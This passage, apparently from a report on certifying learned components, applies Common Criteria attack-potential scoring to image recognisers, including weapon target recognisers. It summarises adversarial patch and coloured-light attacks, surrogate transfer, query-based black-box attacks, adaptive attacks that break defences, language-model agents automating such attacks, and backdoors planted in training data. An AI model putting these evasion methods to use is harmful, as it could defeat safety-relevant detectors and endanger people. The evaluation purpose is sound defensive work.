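A certificate doesn't cover attacks invented after its date. CESG (2010), the arm of GCHQ that certified products, warned that a certified product may still have vulnerabilities, including some found later. This is a fair defence of the early Infineon evaluations, because Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the same inversion algorithm and quotes a 2020 paper that describes it as safe. The defence is weaker for the later evaluations. Cryptographers had known since about 2001 that leaking a few bits of k over several signatures can reveal the key, so uneven timing in a calculation on k was a warning sign. The defence doesn't apply to APACS, which kept the PIN-entry devices in use after seeing the attack.

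Nobody knows how many attacks the evaluations prevented. When a laboratory finds a weakness and the maker fixes it before certification, the public never hears of it. Measuring the benefit would mean having the same attackers spend the same effort on similar products with and without certificates. The cases only hint at a benefit. The PIN-entry devices resisted attacks on the banks' keys, which their designers had concentrated on protecting. Roche needed two years to break a chip that millions of people carry, and he advised them to keep using the affected tokens rather than switch to something without a secure chip.

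Certified chips also attract scrutiny. They protect passports, bank cards and login tokens, so a successful attack on one earns a researcher recognition. Certification documents help attackers choose targets, and Roche used them to work out which chip families shared the library. An uncertified product may have no known flaws only because no skilled researcher has looked for them.

But some certified products have received little public scrutiny. By 2008, more than 200 types of PIN-entry device had been on sale in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues believed theirs was the first open evaluation of any of them. They tested two, and both failed. Even for chips, finding EUCLEAK took an expert with a laboratory who returned to a project he had thought was permanently closed. The number of published flaws is therefore a lower limit on the number that exist, and the gap is probably widest for products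 that are hard to buy or study.

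## How do the five factors apply to a component learned from data?

ISO and IEC are writing a points table for learned components, much as the smartcard industry did for chips. The project, ISO/IEC 25959, covers image recognition by deep learning. Its scope lists face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance but allows use in other fields, so a laboratory could apply the table to a target recogniser.

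### A draft table for image recognition

BSI, the British standards body, set out the reasons for the project in *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. Evaluators have to search public sources for known weaknesses, and for deep learning they would find too many to review. From 2022 to 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title and another 613 with "poisoning attacks", compared with 57 with "buffer overflow". Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,750 would take an evaluator about 11 weeks, and a low-assurance evaluation should take only a few months in all.

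The comparison overstates the difference, because software flaws mostly appear in databases and advisories, not in papers named after them. But a database entry identifies the affected product. A paper on a patch attack describes a weakness that another model may not share, and an evaluator often can't tell without trying the attack on that model.

The proposal is to use attack potential as a filter, so that a laboratory can set aside any paper whose attack requires more attack potential than the claimed level covers. The proposal identifies two obstacles. The general table has nothing specific to deep learning, and its four bands don't match the three assurance levels of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The proposal would restate the five factors in terms that researchers already use: whether the attack is white-box or black-box, hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the number of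 queries (inputs the attacker submits to see how the model responds), and how noticeable the attack is.

The proposal sketches three tiers of risk:

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks the laboratory should concentrate on | Attacks it can mostly set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal use with no security role | Black-box attacks by people who know little about the product or about deep learning | Attacks that train a model to produce a patch |
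| Significant | A checkout that recognises groceries | Physical attacks that someone has demonstrated with real objects | Purely digital changes to an image |
| High | Object detection for self-driving cars | White-box attacks with full knowledge of the training data, the model and its defences | None named |

A target recogniser belongs in the last row, where the laboratory also has to make promising digital attacks work under real camera angles and lighting.

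The first row is flawed because it excludes patches that take training to produce. Once someone has produced one, they can post it as an image file, and anybody with a printer can use it. The smartcard rules deal with this by scoring the development of an attack separately from its repetition, and a table for image recognition would need the same split.

The second row requires evaluators to recognise a physical attack when they read about one, which can be difficult. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge* (2026) describes garment-sized patches trained on 1,324 pictures of people. The researchers pasted all the patches into the pictures digitally, and "physical" refers only to the kind of attacker they had in mind.

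ISO/IEC began the project on 18 September 2025. The working draft reached the end of its comment stage on 25 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page, ISS's *ISO/IEC WD 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. ISO's next stages are a committee draft, an international ballot and final approval. Eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States lead the work. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract for a talk by one of them on 1 October 2026, describes the attack scenarios as still in development and mentions a possible later project to try the ratings on a model product. The table's eventual numbers will therefore start as conventions, like those in the general table.

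A companion project, ISO/IEC 26160, would add notes about AI to the existing assurance requirements and evaluators' tasks, and may add a new class of security requirements for AI. ISO lists it at an earlier stage than the first project, as newly registered with a working group's draft. Both projects grew out of a study that began in April 2024, according to the responsible working group's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Kunming September 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2025). The group is also studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation, which the standard treats as a product on the customer's premises, fits AI.

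Until these documents appear, a laboratory has only the general table. Published experiments give some idea of how each factor would behave.

### Knowledge: the model or a substitute

A white-box attacker needs the trained parameters. If only a few people at the manufacturer can read them, they count as critical information in the general table, worth 11 points. An attacker who trains a surrogate model on public pictures needs no inside information and scores 0 for knowledge of the component. That difference exceeds the combined width of the Enhanced-Basic and Moderate bands. But the evaluator rates the working attack with the lowest total, so the 11 points count only if patches designed on a surrogate fail against the real model.

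How well such patches transfer depends on how similar the two models are and on whether the attacker designed the patch to transfer. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patterns on several versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. Across these versions, the patterns reduced average precision, a standard detection score, by a mean of about 0.37 compared with reference patterns.

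Transfer can also be much weaker. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) took patches made against models that classify whole images and tested them, without adapting them, on five object detectors. The patches had little effect. The score of YOLO-v8, for example, dropped from 36.7 to 33.4 out of 100. When natural noise was also added to the images, it dropped to 15.9, but that comparison has no result for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop.

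Attackers who aim for transfer seem to do better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches designed on YOLO models also worked against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different design, and vice versa. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), researchers designed patches against Faster R-CNN and tested them on other detectors. The patches cut the detectors' confidence by 39% on average when optimised and tested digitally, and by 52% when optimised and tested in the physical world.

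*Got My "Invisibility" Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an attack on a fielded system with secret parameters. The team combined several public face-detection models to find which parts of an image such models generally focus on, then designed patches that draw this focus away from the face so that cameras would not detect it. Seventeen volunteers wore laser-printed patches on their cheeks in front of four brands of phone, a laptop and a surveillance camera. The team knew nothing about the software in these devices. The paper reports that the patches defeated the devices' face detection, even when people wore hats or glasses. It attributes the low success rate of an earlier attempt to poor transfer from the public model to the target.

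An evaluator therefore shouldn't award points for secret parameters until he has tried patches designed to transfer from other models, and failed. He should also ask how secret the training recipe is. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) targeted a YOLOv3 model trained first on a public collection of everyday pictures and then on a public collection of cars seen from above. An opponent who guessed such a recipe could train a similar model without stealing anything.

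### Time: computing and defeating defences

The people drafting the standard suggest measuring effort in GPU time. GPU time is easy to count but has little effect on the general score, because an attacker can finish sooner by using more machines. Suppose a patch takes 10,000 GPU hours. On one card this is over a year, which scores 19. On 100 cards it takes about four days, which scores 1, plus 4 if the evaluator classes the cards as specialised equipment. The evaluator uses the lower total, so 10,000 GPU hours add at most 5 points.

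People's time matters more, especially the time needed to get past a defence. Many makers would add a defence, such as a filter that finds and covers suspicious patches before the recogniser sees the image. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the attack to the defence, for example by optimising the patch against the filter and the recogniser together.

Published defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Individual papers have broken eight, nine, ten and thirteen defences. Most of these defences protect against small changes spread over a whole image, but patch defences have had similar problems. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit, made from cloth printed with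 a repeating pattern, defeated several defences. The pattern's large size matters because many defences expect a small patch.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports more mixed results. Adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches, but had little effect on another defence, PAD. Defences with a random element also held up better, since an attacker can't optimise precisely against a defence that changes each time. These results set a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, because someone else may design a better adaptive attack against PAD, and many of the thirty broken defences also looked sound at first.

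Carlini and colleagues also observe that researchers usually don't consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, and that they think it much easier than breaking a traditional security system. An evaluator who relies on public sources may therefore find no attack on a maker's particular defence simply because such an attack wouldn't be publishable. For a learned component, the evaluator has to build the adaptive attack himself, and the score should include the time this takes. If an expert needs a month, the attack scores 4 points for time and 6 for expertise, or 10 before knowledge, access and equipment are counted.

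### Access: queries and physical trials

A black-box attacker uses queries in place of knowledge of the model. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, attacked three detectors using only the labels and confidence scores returned for each image. Their program places a small patch in a promising spot, makes random changes to its pixels, moves towards the changes that lower the detector's confidence, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. It suppressed the correct label in 78% of images for YOLOv5, 90% for Faster R-CNN and 59% for YOLOS, a detector with a newer architecture.

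The median number of queries was 177 for Faster R-CNN. For YOLOv5, the paper gives 49 in one place and 1,079 in another, and its comparisons between variants use the second figure. Each patch was made for one image, so it might not hide a vehicle from every side. The paper cites an earlier black-box attack that produced a single patch for many images within 110,000 queries.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues had even less feedback in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024). Their attack, AdvColor, shines coloured light on a printed photo of someone's face so that a face recognition system accepts the print as a live person. They searched for the right colour in simulation and saw only whether the model classified each image as genuine or fake. The search took 76 queries on average when the simulated photos were perfect, and 24,315 when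 the colour also had to survive changes in angle, distance and brightness. The longer search tested 30 candidate colours per round, each under 40 random conditions, so it used 1,200 queries a round for about 20 rounds.

To put these numbers on the general scale, suppose an attacker has a locked device, shows it pictures on a screen, and needs ten seconds for each:

| Attack | Queries | Time at ten seconds each | Points for time | Points for access, if his time with the device is limited |
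|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, Faster R-CNN | 177 | 30 minutes | 0 | 1 |
| One image, YOLOv5 | 1,079 | 3 hours | 0 | 1 |
| Coloured light, robust to conditions | 24,315 | 2.8 days | 1 | 4 |
| One patch for many images | 110,000 | 12.7 days | 2 | 4 |

Going from 177 queries to 110,000 adds 5 points at most. The number of queries starts to matter when the product limits them. If the device accepted only 100 pictures a day, the coloured-light search would take 243 days and score 19 for time. Such a limit works like the lockout in the methodology's pass-number example, and a maker could state it as a security requirement that evaluators can check as usual. The limit does nothing against an attacker who works on a surrogate.

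Physical trials are the other kind of access. An attacker who has optimised a patch on a computer has to test it physically to find out whether it will still work once it is printed and seen from a distance in sunlight. Woo and Lee tested their patches on three cars, which they filmed from the height of a ten-storey building (about 40 metres) and from a drone at about 60 metres. They put one type of patch on the car's roof and laid another, made of strips, on the ground around it. They measured the model's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present.

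In simulation, the strips cut the model's score to 14% of normal and the roof patch cut it to 27%. On the street, the roof patch worked better, cutting the score to between 20% and 34% of normal, while the strips cut it to 43% in one series and 75% in another. In the car park, the score with a roof patch was 21% of normal in one shaded series and 75% in one sunny series. Simulating rain, fog and snow while designing the patches didn't help.

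An evaluator who had tested only in simulation would have picked the wrong attack. He might have rated the strips, which did poorly outdoors, as the main threat and underestimated the roof patch. But the outdoor trials needed no access to anyone else's equipment. They took a few cars, a tall building, a drone, and a model the researchers already had. The 7,351 frames they analysed amount to about five minutes of video at 25 frames a second. An attacker with his own vehicles can repeat such trials as often as he likes, so the window of opportunity for physical trials normally scores 0.

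### Equipment: printers, lamps and graphics cards

Nearly everything in these experiments is standard equipment. Woo and Lee used a workstation with a single consumer graphics card, and even the smartcard rules class a high-end card as standard. They printed the roof patch on coated paper at 1,189 by 841 millimetres, a size that many copy shops offer. The light source and tripod for AdvColor cost less than $38 together, and the camera was a phone. Over 96% of the lit photos passed the check for live faces, compared with 7% of the printed photos without the light. The success rate against the complete system, which also checks image quality and matches the face to an identity, was 88%.

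The equipment factor therefore barely distinguishes one attack on a camera from another. It would distinguish them if the recogniser used a sensor that ordinary printing can't fool. For example, a pattern meant to fool an infrared camera would need materials that differ in temperature or in how they emit heat, and probably a thermal camera to check them.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in the face recognition industry about which attacks worry them. Respondents considered obvious but cheap attacks more dangerous than sophisticated ones that nobody would notice. This is relevant to the draft standard's suggestion to rate how noticeable an attack is. Being noticeable hinders an attacker only if somebody is watching, although most academic work assumes that a good attack has to be invisible because the first papers defined it that way. It doesn't matter at an unattended door, but it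 does on a vehicle if a person checks the weapon's image before the weapon acts. That person belongs to the operational environment, so an evaluator could account for him under the window of opportunity, as evaluators already do for guards, without adding a sixth factor.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues show that a more visible attack can take less effort. Their program's adjustable patch covered a median of 8% of the image, and the attack on YOLOv5 took 1,079 queries. A fixed patch covering 15% took 133 queries, with a slightly lower success rate of 71%. If nobody objects to large patches, the attack needs about one eighth as many queries.

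### Expertise: published code and AI agents

Inventing a method like these takes an expert, as the general table defines the term, but running one takes less skill. MohajerAnsari et al., Cao et al. and Ma et al. all put their code online, and *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) lists general libraries for testing models against attacks, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox. A proficient person could probably use such code against a new detector, which would lower the expertise rating from 6 points to 3. Some AdvColor colours work on many faces, so a person repeating that attack needs only a lamp and the colour values, and counts as a layman, who scores 0.

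AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task by itself, could lower the rating for the inventive part too. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well agents can produce images that defeat a defence, given its paper and code. It has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the first version, in March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the published defences. In the final version, later that year, a combination of agents reached 37%, and 87% on the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone managed 30%, against 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5.

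Those models are well behind the ones available at the end of 2026, so 37% is best treated as a minimum. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that repeatedly revised their own code within a fixed computing budget found better algorithms for attacking language models than the best existing ones. The benchmark covers the work that used to require an expert, but it leaves out part of an attack on a recogniser. Its agents receive the defence's code and produce digital images, and somebody still has to paint the vehicle and test whether the paint works.

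An agent could lower an attack's score substantially, because it reduces both the time and the expertise needed. Suppose an adaptive attack takes an expert three months with public information and standard equipment. It scores 10 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 16, and a recogniser could pass at AVA_VAN.3 despite it. If a layman with an agent can do the same in a week, the attack scores 1 and the recogniser fails every level. A certificate for a learned component would have to state either which agents the attacker is assumed to have or when the rating expires.

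Agents could also help the laboratory by reading the 2,750 papers and trying many more adaptive attacks than a human evaluator has time for. *Claudini* argues that such automated attacks should be the minimum test for any new defence. An evaluator who doesn't use them would be weaker than the attacker he is supposed to imitate.

### What counts as a wrong answer

A pass concerns attacks that defeat a security requirement, so someone has to specify what the product should do. That is easy for a smartcard, whose key must not leave the card. A recogniser has no such rule for each image. According to Berghoff and colleagues, its developers instead specify a level of performance over a range of expected images. The training labels come closest to stating the right answer for a particular image, but Berghoff and colleagues cite work in which up to 30% of the labels in a data set were wrong.

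Physical tests avoid part of this problem because the tester knows what is in front of the camera. If the requirement is that the recogniser never labels a marked ambulance as a tank, the tester needs no other source of truth. He still has to decide which ambulances count, because even a person could not recognise one that is three pixels wide or mostly behind a wall. The requirement would have to give a maximum distance, a minimum size in the image, and a limit on how much of the vehicle may be hidden.

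An attack is harder to define when the aim is to hide a vehicle. Armies have long covered tanks with nets and branches, and a recogniser that misses a tank under a tarpaulin has not obviously been defeated, since a soldier might miss it too. Woo and Lee's control experiment shows how much of an apparent attack can be plain covering. They measured detection with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the cars without reporting cars that aren't there. The score was 56 with no patch, 6 with the optimised roof patch, and 20 with a random pattern of the same size, so the random pattern caused a drop almost three-quarters as large as the optimised one did. But the optimised pattern reduced the objectness score by 73%, against 29% for the random one.

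Those results support two claims. If the recogniser is required to find the car, the easiest attack is a large sheet of random colours, which scores close to 0, so the evaluator doesn't need to rate any optimised patch. If the requirement is that a specially designed pattern shouldn't do much more harm than an ordinary cover, every test needs an ordinary cover as a control, and the score applies to the extra harm the pattern does. A commander would care more about the first claim, although the second is closer to what people mean by resistance to adversarial attacks.

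A protection profile would normally settle such questions for a whole type of product. The Common Criteria Users Forum brings together the groups that write these profiles, and CCUF (2026) lists nine of them, for products such as databases, network devices and biometric systems. None is for AI, though the forum put AI on the agenda of its April 2026 workshop as a possible subject for a new group. The class of AI requirements under discussion for ISO/IEC 26160 could supply some of the wording for an AI profile. In ICCC's *Panel Discussion*, the organisers of the 2026 Common Criteria conference wrote that present methods "might not fully capture the security posture of AI systems".

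### Attacks that work some of the time

The other mismatch is that the points table is for rating an attack that succeeds, but an attack on a recogniser succeeds at some rate. Ordinary attacks can be unreliable too, and an evaluator can allow for luck with a written justification. But an attacker who guesses a pass number finds out whether it opens the account. A patch might fool the recogniser from the left but not from the right, and the attacker may never find out.

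The success rate also depends on whether one counts single frames or whole encounters. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, printed a pattern on clothing to hide people from cameras mounted high above a street. In physical trials, the attack succeeded 74.8% of the time against a YOLO detector. Suppose that a patch with the same success rate is used to hide a vehicle, and that a weapon looks at the vehicle ten times and acts if it recognises it once. If each look were an independent trial, the patch would hide the vehicle all ten times with a probability of only 0.748^10, or about 5%. But consecutive frames resemble each other, so a patch that works in one tends to work in the next, and Huang and colleagues optimised their pattern for long unbroken runs of missed detections. The true figure could be anywhere between 5% and 75%, and the per-frame rate alone isn't enough to determine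 it.

Nor can an evaluator avoid the problem by picking a threshold, such as counting only attacks that succeed at least half the time. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report how success accumulates as their patch grows from 40 to 160 pixels on a side:

| Detector | Success by 80 pixels | Success by 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 43–50% | 65–70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 70–80% | 86–87% |
| YOLOS | 40–42% | About 60% |

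With a threshold of 50%, YOLOv5 roughly withstands the smaller patch and fails against the larger. With a threshold of 40%, the same detector fails against both of the same patches. Success is also defined by thresholds, since a patch counts as successful if it lowers the detector's confidence in the original label by at least 0.25 and to no more than 0.10. A different rule would change every figure in the table.

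The remedy is to report effort and success together. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library for testing image models, recommends measuring performance as a function of attack effort, such as the size of the change to the image or the number of queries. The tester measures performance without an attack, called clean performance, then attacks every image and measures again. Robust performance is the result over all images, and adversarial performance is the result over only the images the model got right before the attack.

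Suppose a recogniser labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack with 1,000 queries per picture leaves 600 of those 900 correct. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 60%, and adversarial accuracy is 600/900, or 67%. The tester repeats this for 100 queries, 10,000 queries and so on, and plots the results. The curve resembles the security function that Littlewood and colleagues proposed and has a similar weakness, because queries and patch size each cover only one aspect of effort. The curve for a white-box attacker would look quite different, and there is no agreed way to put the two on one axis.

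### The biometric precedent

Biometric evaluation has already combined attack potential with success rates. Fingerprint readers and face recognition systems are also mostly learned components, and they face physical fakes that work some of the time. ISO/IEC 19989 adapts the Common Criteria to such systems, and a joint ISO/IEC group is revising part 1 of that standard, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025). ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to test whether a system detects fakes.

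Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, testers group the fakes into species. A species is a set of fakes made in the same way, such as silicone fingers from one recipe or photos from one kind of printer. The tester presents many examples of each species and records the share that the system wrongly accepts as genuine. This share is the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER. To summarise the results for a level of attack potential, he takes the highest rate among the species that an attacker of that level could make:

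APCER(level) = the largest APCER of any species whose attack potential is at or below that level

Taking the highest rate keeps many good results from masking one serious weakness. Cao and colleagues note that their success rate resembles APCER, so their figures can illustrate this. The system they tested wrongly accepted 7% of plain printed photos and over 96% of photos under coloured light. Since a layman can repeat both attacks with cheap equipment, both belong to the lowest level, and the rate for that level is over 96%. The average, about 52%, would not match any actual attacker's success rate, because anyone who knew about the coloured light would use it.

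Testers also report how often the system rejects genuine users, because a reader that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero but be useless. Similarly, a target recogniser that never labelled anything as a tank would never mistake an ambulance for one, so any claim about how rarely a recogniser mistakes ambulances for tanks would have to come with a figure for how many real tanks it finds.

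This approach fits a target recogniser better than a pass-or-fail verdict, but patches can't be grouped by material as fake fingers can. People make fake fingers from a limited number of materials, most of which a tester can buy, whereas an optimiser can produce new patches endlessly. The tester would have to define a species by method, for example "patches of up to one square metre, designed on a public surrogate with a published program". A better program would create a new species, and the highest rate might jump, just as AdvColor raised a rate from 7% to 96%.

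Testing also requires many trials. As with natural errors, showing that a species succeeds less than about 1% of the time takes 300 independent trials without a success, so a claim that covers ten species needs 3,000. Testing a fingerprint reader that many times takes a few weeks. For an aerial recogniser, each independent trial needs a vehicle in a new place, under different light and seen from another angle. Woo and Lee's thousands of frames came from three cars at two sites, so they count as a few dozen trials at best.

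For each type of attack, Shapira and colleagues score how feasible it is for a particular attacker against a particular system, look up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research, and combine both with the expected harm into one risk score. On six systems, the resulting rankings agreed well with those of experts. This is a sensible way to decide which attacks to test first, but it can't replace the tests, because the success rates come from other people's models. The single score also combines effort and success rate, which the biometric method keeps separate, so an attack that takes little effort and works one time in ten could get the same score as one that takes a lot of effort and almost always works.

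## Can the scale describe the adversary a weapon faces?

The attack-potential scale was developed around commercial products, and it stops distinguishing between attackers at a level far below a state's resources. A weapon component could pass at the highest level and still be defeated by an enemy government, or even by a single engineer who spends enough time on it.

### Where the points run out

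The time factor gives the same 19 points to every attack that takes more than six months, and an expert adds 6. An attack that takes one expert seven months with a laptop and public information therefore scores 25, the start of the Beyond High band, so a product that he can break this way may still pass at AVA_VAN.5.

| Attack | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, seven months, a laptop, public information | 19 + 6 | 25 |
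| EUCLEAK, as Roche developed it | 19 + 6 + 1 + 4 | 30 |
| Fifty experts in several fields, five years, several kinds of purpose-built equipment | 19 + 8 + 9 | 36 |

All three attacks are rated Beyond High, although the first takes seven months and the last takes 250 years of work. The rating means only that an attack is above the range a laboratory has to cover. An evaluator at AVA_VAN.5 can leave out any attack they rate at 25 points or more, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether a state could carry out such an attack.

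A state can also lower its time score by using more people, because evaluators score the attackers' level of skill but not their number. Suppose that breaking a device takes twelve months of expert work that can be divided evenly. One expert scores 19 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 25, but twelve experts in the same field finish in a month and score 4 + 6 = 10. The lower total counts, so the device fails AVA_VAN.3. Research seldom divides this easily, but a search for weaknesses in a large program partly does, so an evaluator who assumes a lone attacker will rate the device too highly.

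The table could easily have more rows, but evidence for them would be hard to get. Under the constant-hazard assumption, a laboratory would need thirty expert-years of failed attacks to show that a breach takes at least ten expert-years on average.

### How war changes the factors

Unlike a smartcard maker, a weapon maker can't estimate how many samples an attacker could get, because weapons that miss or fail to explode end up with the enemy, who can study them for as long as he likes. Access to the weapon then adds at most one point to the rating. The rating may also lose the points it gives for secret design information, if the enemy can read the model out of a captured weapon.

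A state can also spend years of peace developing attacks and keep them unused until a war. Once war begins, both sides adapt. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compare this with the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that noticed and replaced a defeated device sooner gained the advantage. They estimate that developing a countermeasure for an AI system takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours. Noticing the attack could take any length of time, since it depends on luck and on how often someone checks.

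An attack-potential rating becomes outdated faster for a weapon used in war than for a bank card, and an update meant to stop one attack may change the scores of other attacks.

### American threat levels and tiers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to match protection to the adversary in its Information Assurance Technical Framework (release 3.1, 2002). A system's owner chose one of five levels for the value of the information and one of seven for the threat. The lowest threat level covered accidents. The top two both described extremely sophisticated adversaries with abundant resources, but differed in the risk the adversary would take, which was little at level 6 and extreme at level 7, such as for a state in a time of crisis. A table then recommended an evaluation assurance level for each combination, up to EAL7 for the most valuable information and the most dangerous adversary.

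The Common Criteria point system has no factor for an attacker's willingness to take risks, although that willingness affects the window of opportunity. Guards make access "difficult", a rating worth 10 points, largely because attackers fear detection, but soldiers storming a depot don't mind being seen.

The framework had the opposite weakness. It matched adversaries to EALs, which mostly measure how much the evaluators examine. Even EAL7 assumes only a High attacker, so an owner who expected to face a state in a crisis would have bought a product that a single expert might break in seven months. The table also lost most of its usefulness when the US certification scheme moved to fixed protection profiles, because buyers could no longer ask that scheme for an EAL6 product.

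The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, instead sorted cyber adversaries by what they can do in its 2013 report on resilient military systems. The report has six tiers. Adversaries in tiers 1 and 2 exploit known vulnerabilities, those in tiers 3 and 4 discover new ones, and those in tiers 5 and 6 create them. A tier 5 state might spend years and billions of dollars creating vulnerabilities, for example by altering a commercial product during its design or delivery. A tier 6 state can combine this with all its military and intelligence capabilities.

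The five factors describe the top tiers badly. Evaluators score the effort of attacking a product that its maker built honestly, but a tier 5 adversary inserts a weakness into the product. For a learned component, he could plant a backdoor in the training data. The Common Criteria have separate requirements for security at the developer's site, but they don't assign points to the effort of defeating that security.

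The Board thought it impossible to defend fully against tier 5 and 6 attacks and said the United States would also have to deter them. It had no test for which tier a product could withstand, so a claim can use the tiers to describe the adversary but not as evidence that the product would withstand it.

### Separation kernels

Defence organisations have also used the Common Criteria for demanding systems. A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into partitions and controls which of them may exchange data, so that programs handling secret data can share an aircraft's processor with programs handling unclassified data. In 2007 the US government published a protection profile for separation kernels in environments that require "high robustness". Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, a kernel used in military aircraft, passed an evaluation against that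 profile in 2008, at EAL6 with additional requirements.

The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011, explaining that a kernel's conformance did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system around it. The same limit would apply to a target recogniser, since a strong rating for the model wouldn't cover the camera or data link that feeds it.

The European project EURO-MILS wrote its own rating rules for separation kernels. Bergé, Furgel and colleagues (2015), in *Addendum to CEM*, explain that the general methodology of the time had no guidance for AVA_VAN.5. They borrowed the split between identification and exploitation from the smartcard rules, but kept the general method's window of opportunity and widened it to cover the difficulty of obtaining a working sample. An attack that requires an accomplice in the factory or storage depot, for example, counts as difficult.

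They also replaced elapsed time with workload. A month means 180 hours of work, and each hour a machine runs unattended counts as a third of an hour. Twelve experts who each work for a month have done far more than a month's work, so a large team no longer has an advantage. But the scale stops at "over one month", even sooner than the general scale does.

Suppose experts in several fields spend three years building an attack on a kernel, using public information and sophisticated software they write themselves. Afterwards, anyone with an ordinary computer can run the attack within an hour.

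| Factor | General method | EURO-MILS: identification | EURO-MILS: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Expertise | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge and access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 34 | 15 | 2 |

The general method rates this attack Beyond High. Under the EURO-MILS rules it scores 17, so the kernel resists only Basic attackers, the lowest rating it can have. One of the project's tables gives 1 point instead of 2 for standard equipment in exploitation, but this doesn't change the band. An air force would learn more from the lower rating, because every aircraft with the same kernel is exposed once the enemy has developed the attack.

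Bergé and colleagues also give a rule for attacks with several steps, such as breaking open a protective box and then attacking the kernel inside. The evaluator adds the scores of the steps and then removes any double counting. An expert who works on two steps counts once, but the time spent on both is added, whereas different experts can work in parallel. This rule would settle some of the doubt about how to score the chain of four phone weaknesses that O'Donoghue described.

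The EURO-MILS rules did not join the supporting documents that the EU scheme lists for its top two levels.

### What RAND found about effort in the field

Zhang and colleagues asked what an enemy would need to know and do, though they did not score attacks in points. In their scenario, the US military uses cameras, radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable asset that the enemy is trying to hide. AI systems analyse the data, and people check the detections.

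They began with the value of knowing the model, using a small image classifier that labelled 73% of its test pictures correctly. The attacker either had the model itself or trained a substitute, with more or less information about the original:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
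| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping only the parameters secret, which could be worth 11 points on the scale, preserved two percentage points of accuracy in this test. Keeping the training data and the design secret as well preserved ten. The test favoured the attacker, who could change every pixel digitally and whose data closely resembled the defender's. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures to make them less like the defender's, the model's accuracy rose only to 20%.

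They also considered keeping spare models in wartime and replacing any that the enemy may have stolen. Splitting the available data among the models makes each one weaker. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under the attack from complete ignorance was 10–12%, hardly better than the original model's 8% after it was stolen. Frequent replacement therefore does little to limit how long an attack remains useful if patterns designed on a substitute still work.

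The attack worked less well in the outdoor trial. The team fixed printed patches to a Jeep and laid others along its route, while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors, and when added digitally, the patches cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep they disrupted detection at some heights, but they stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

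Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which would suit only targets that seldom move. They calculated that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, it would fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough to track a vehicle. That assumes errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

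These results apply only partly to a target recogniser. A surveillance aircraft may be 250 kilometres away, but a weapon that flies at its target images the pattern at close range. The height limit also isn't fixed, since Woo and Lee's roof patches still lowered a detector's confidence at heights of 40 to 60 metres.

For the other sensors, simpler methods did at least as well. Adding a simulated metal reflector one foot wide to each vehicle in radar images lowered the detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the detector on such images raised its score to 56. A sophisticated attack on software that identifies speakers lowered its accuracy from 82% to 70%, while adding static lowered it to 56% and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. An evaluator who tried only the sophisticated attack would therefore overrate the product.

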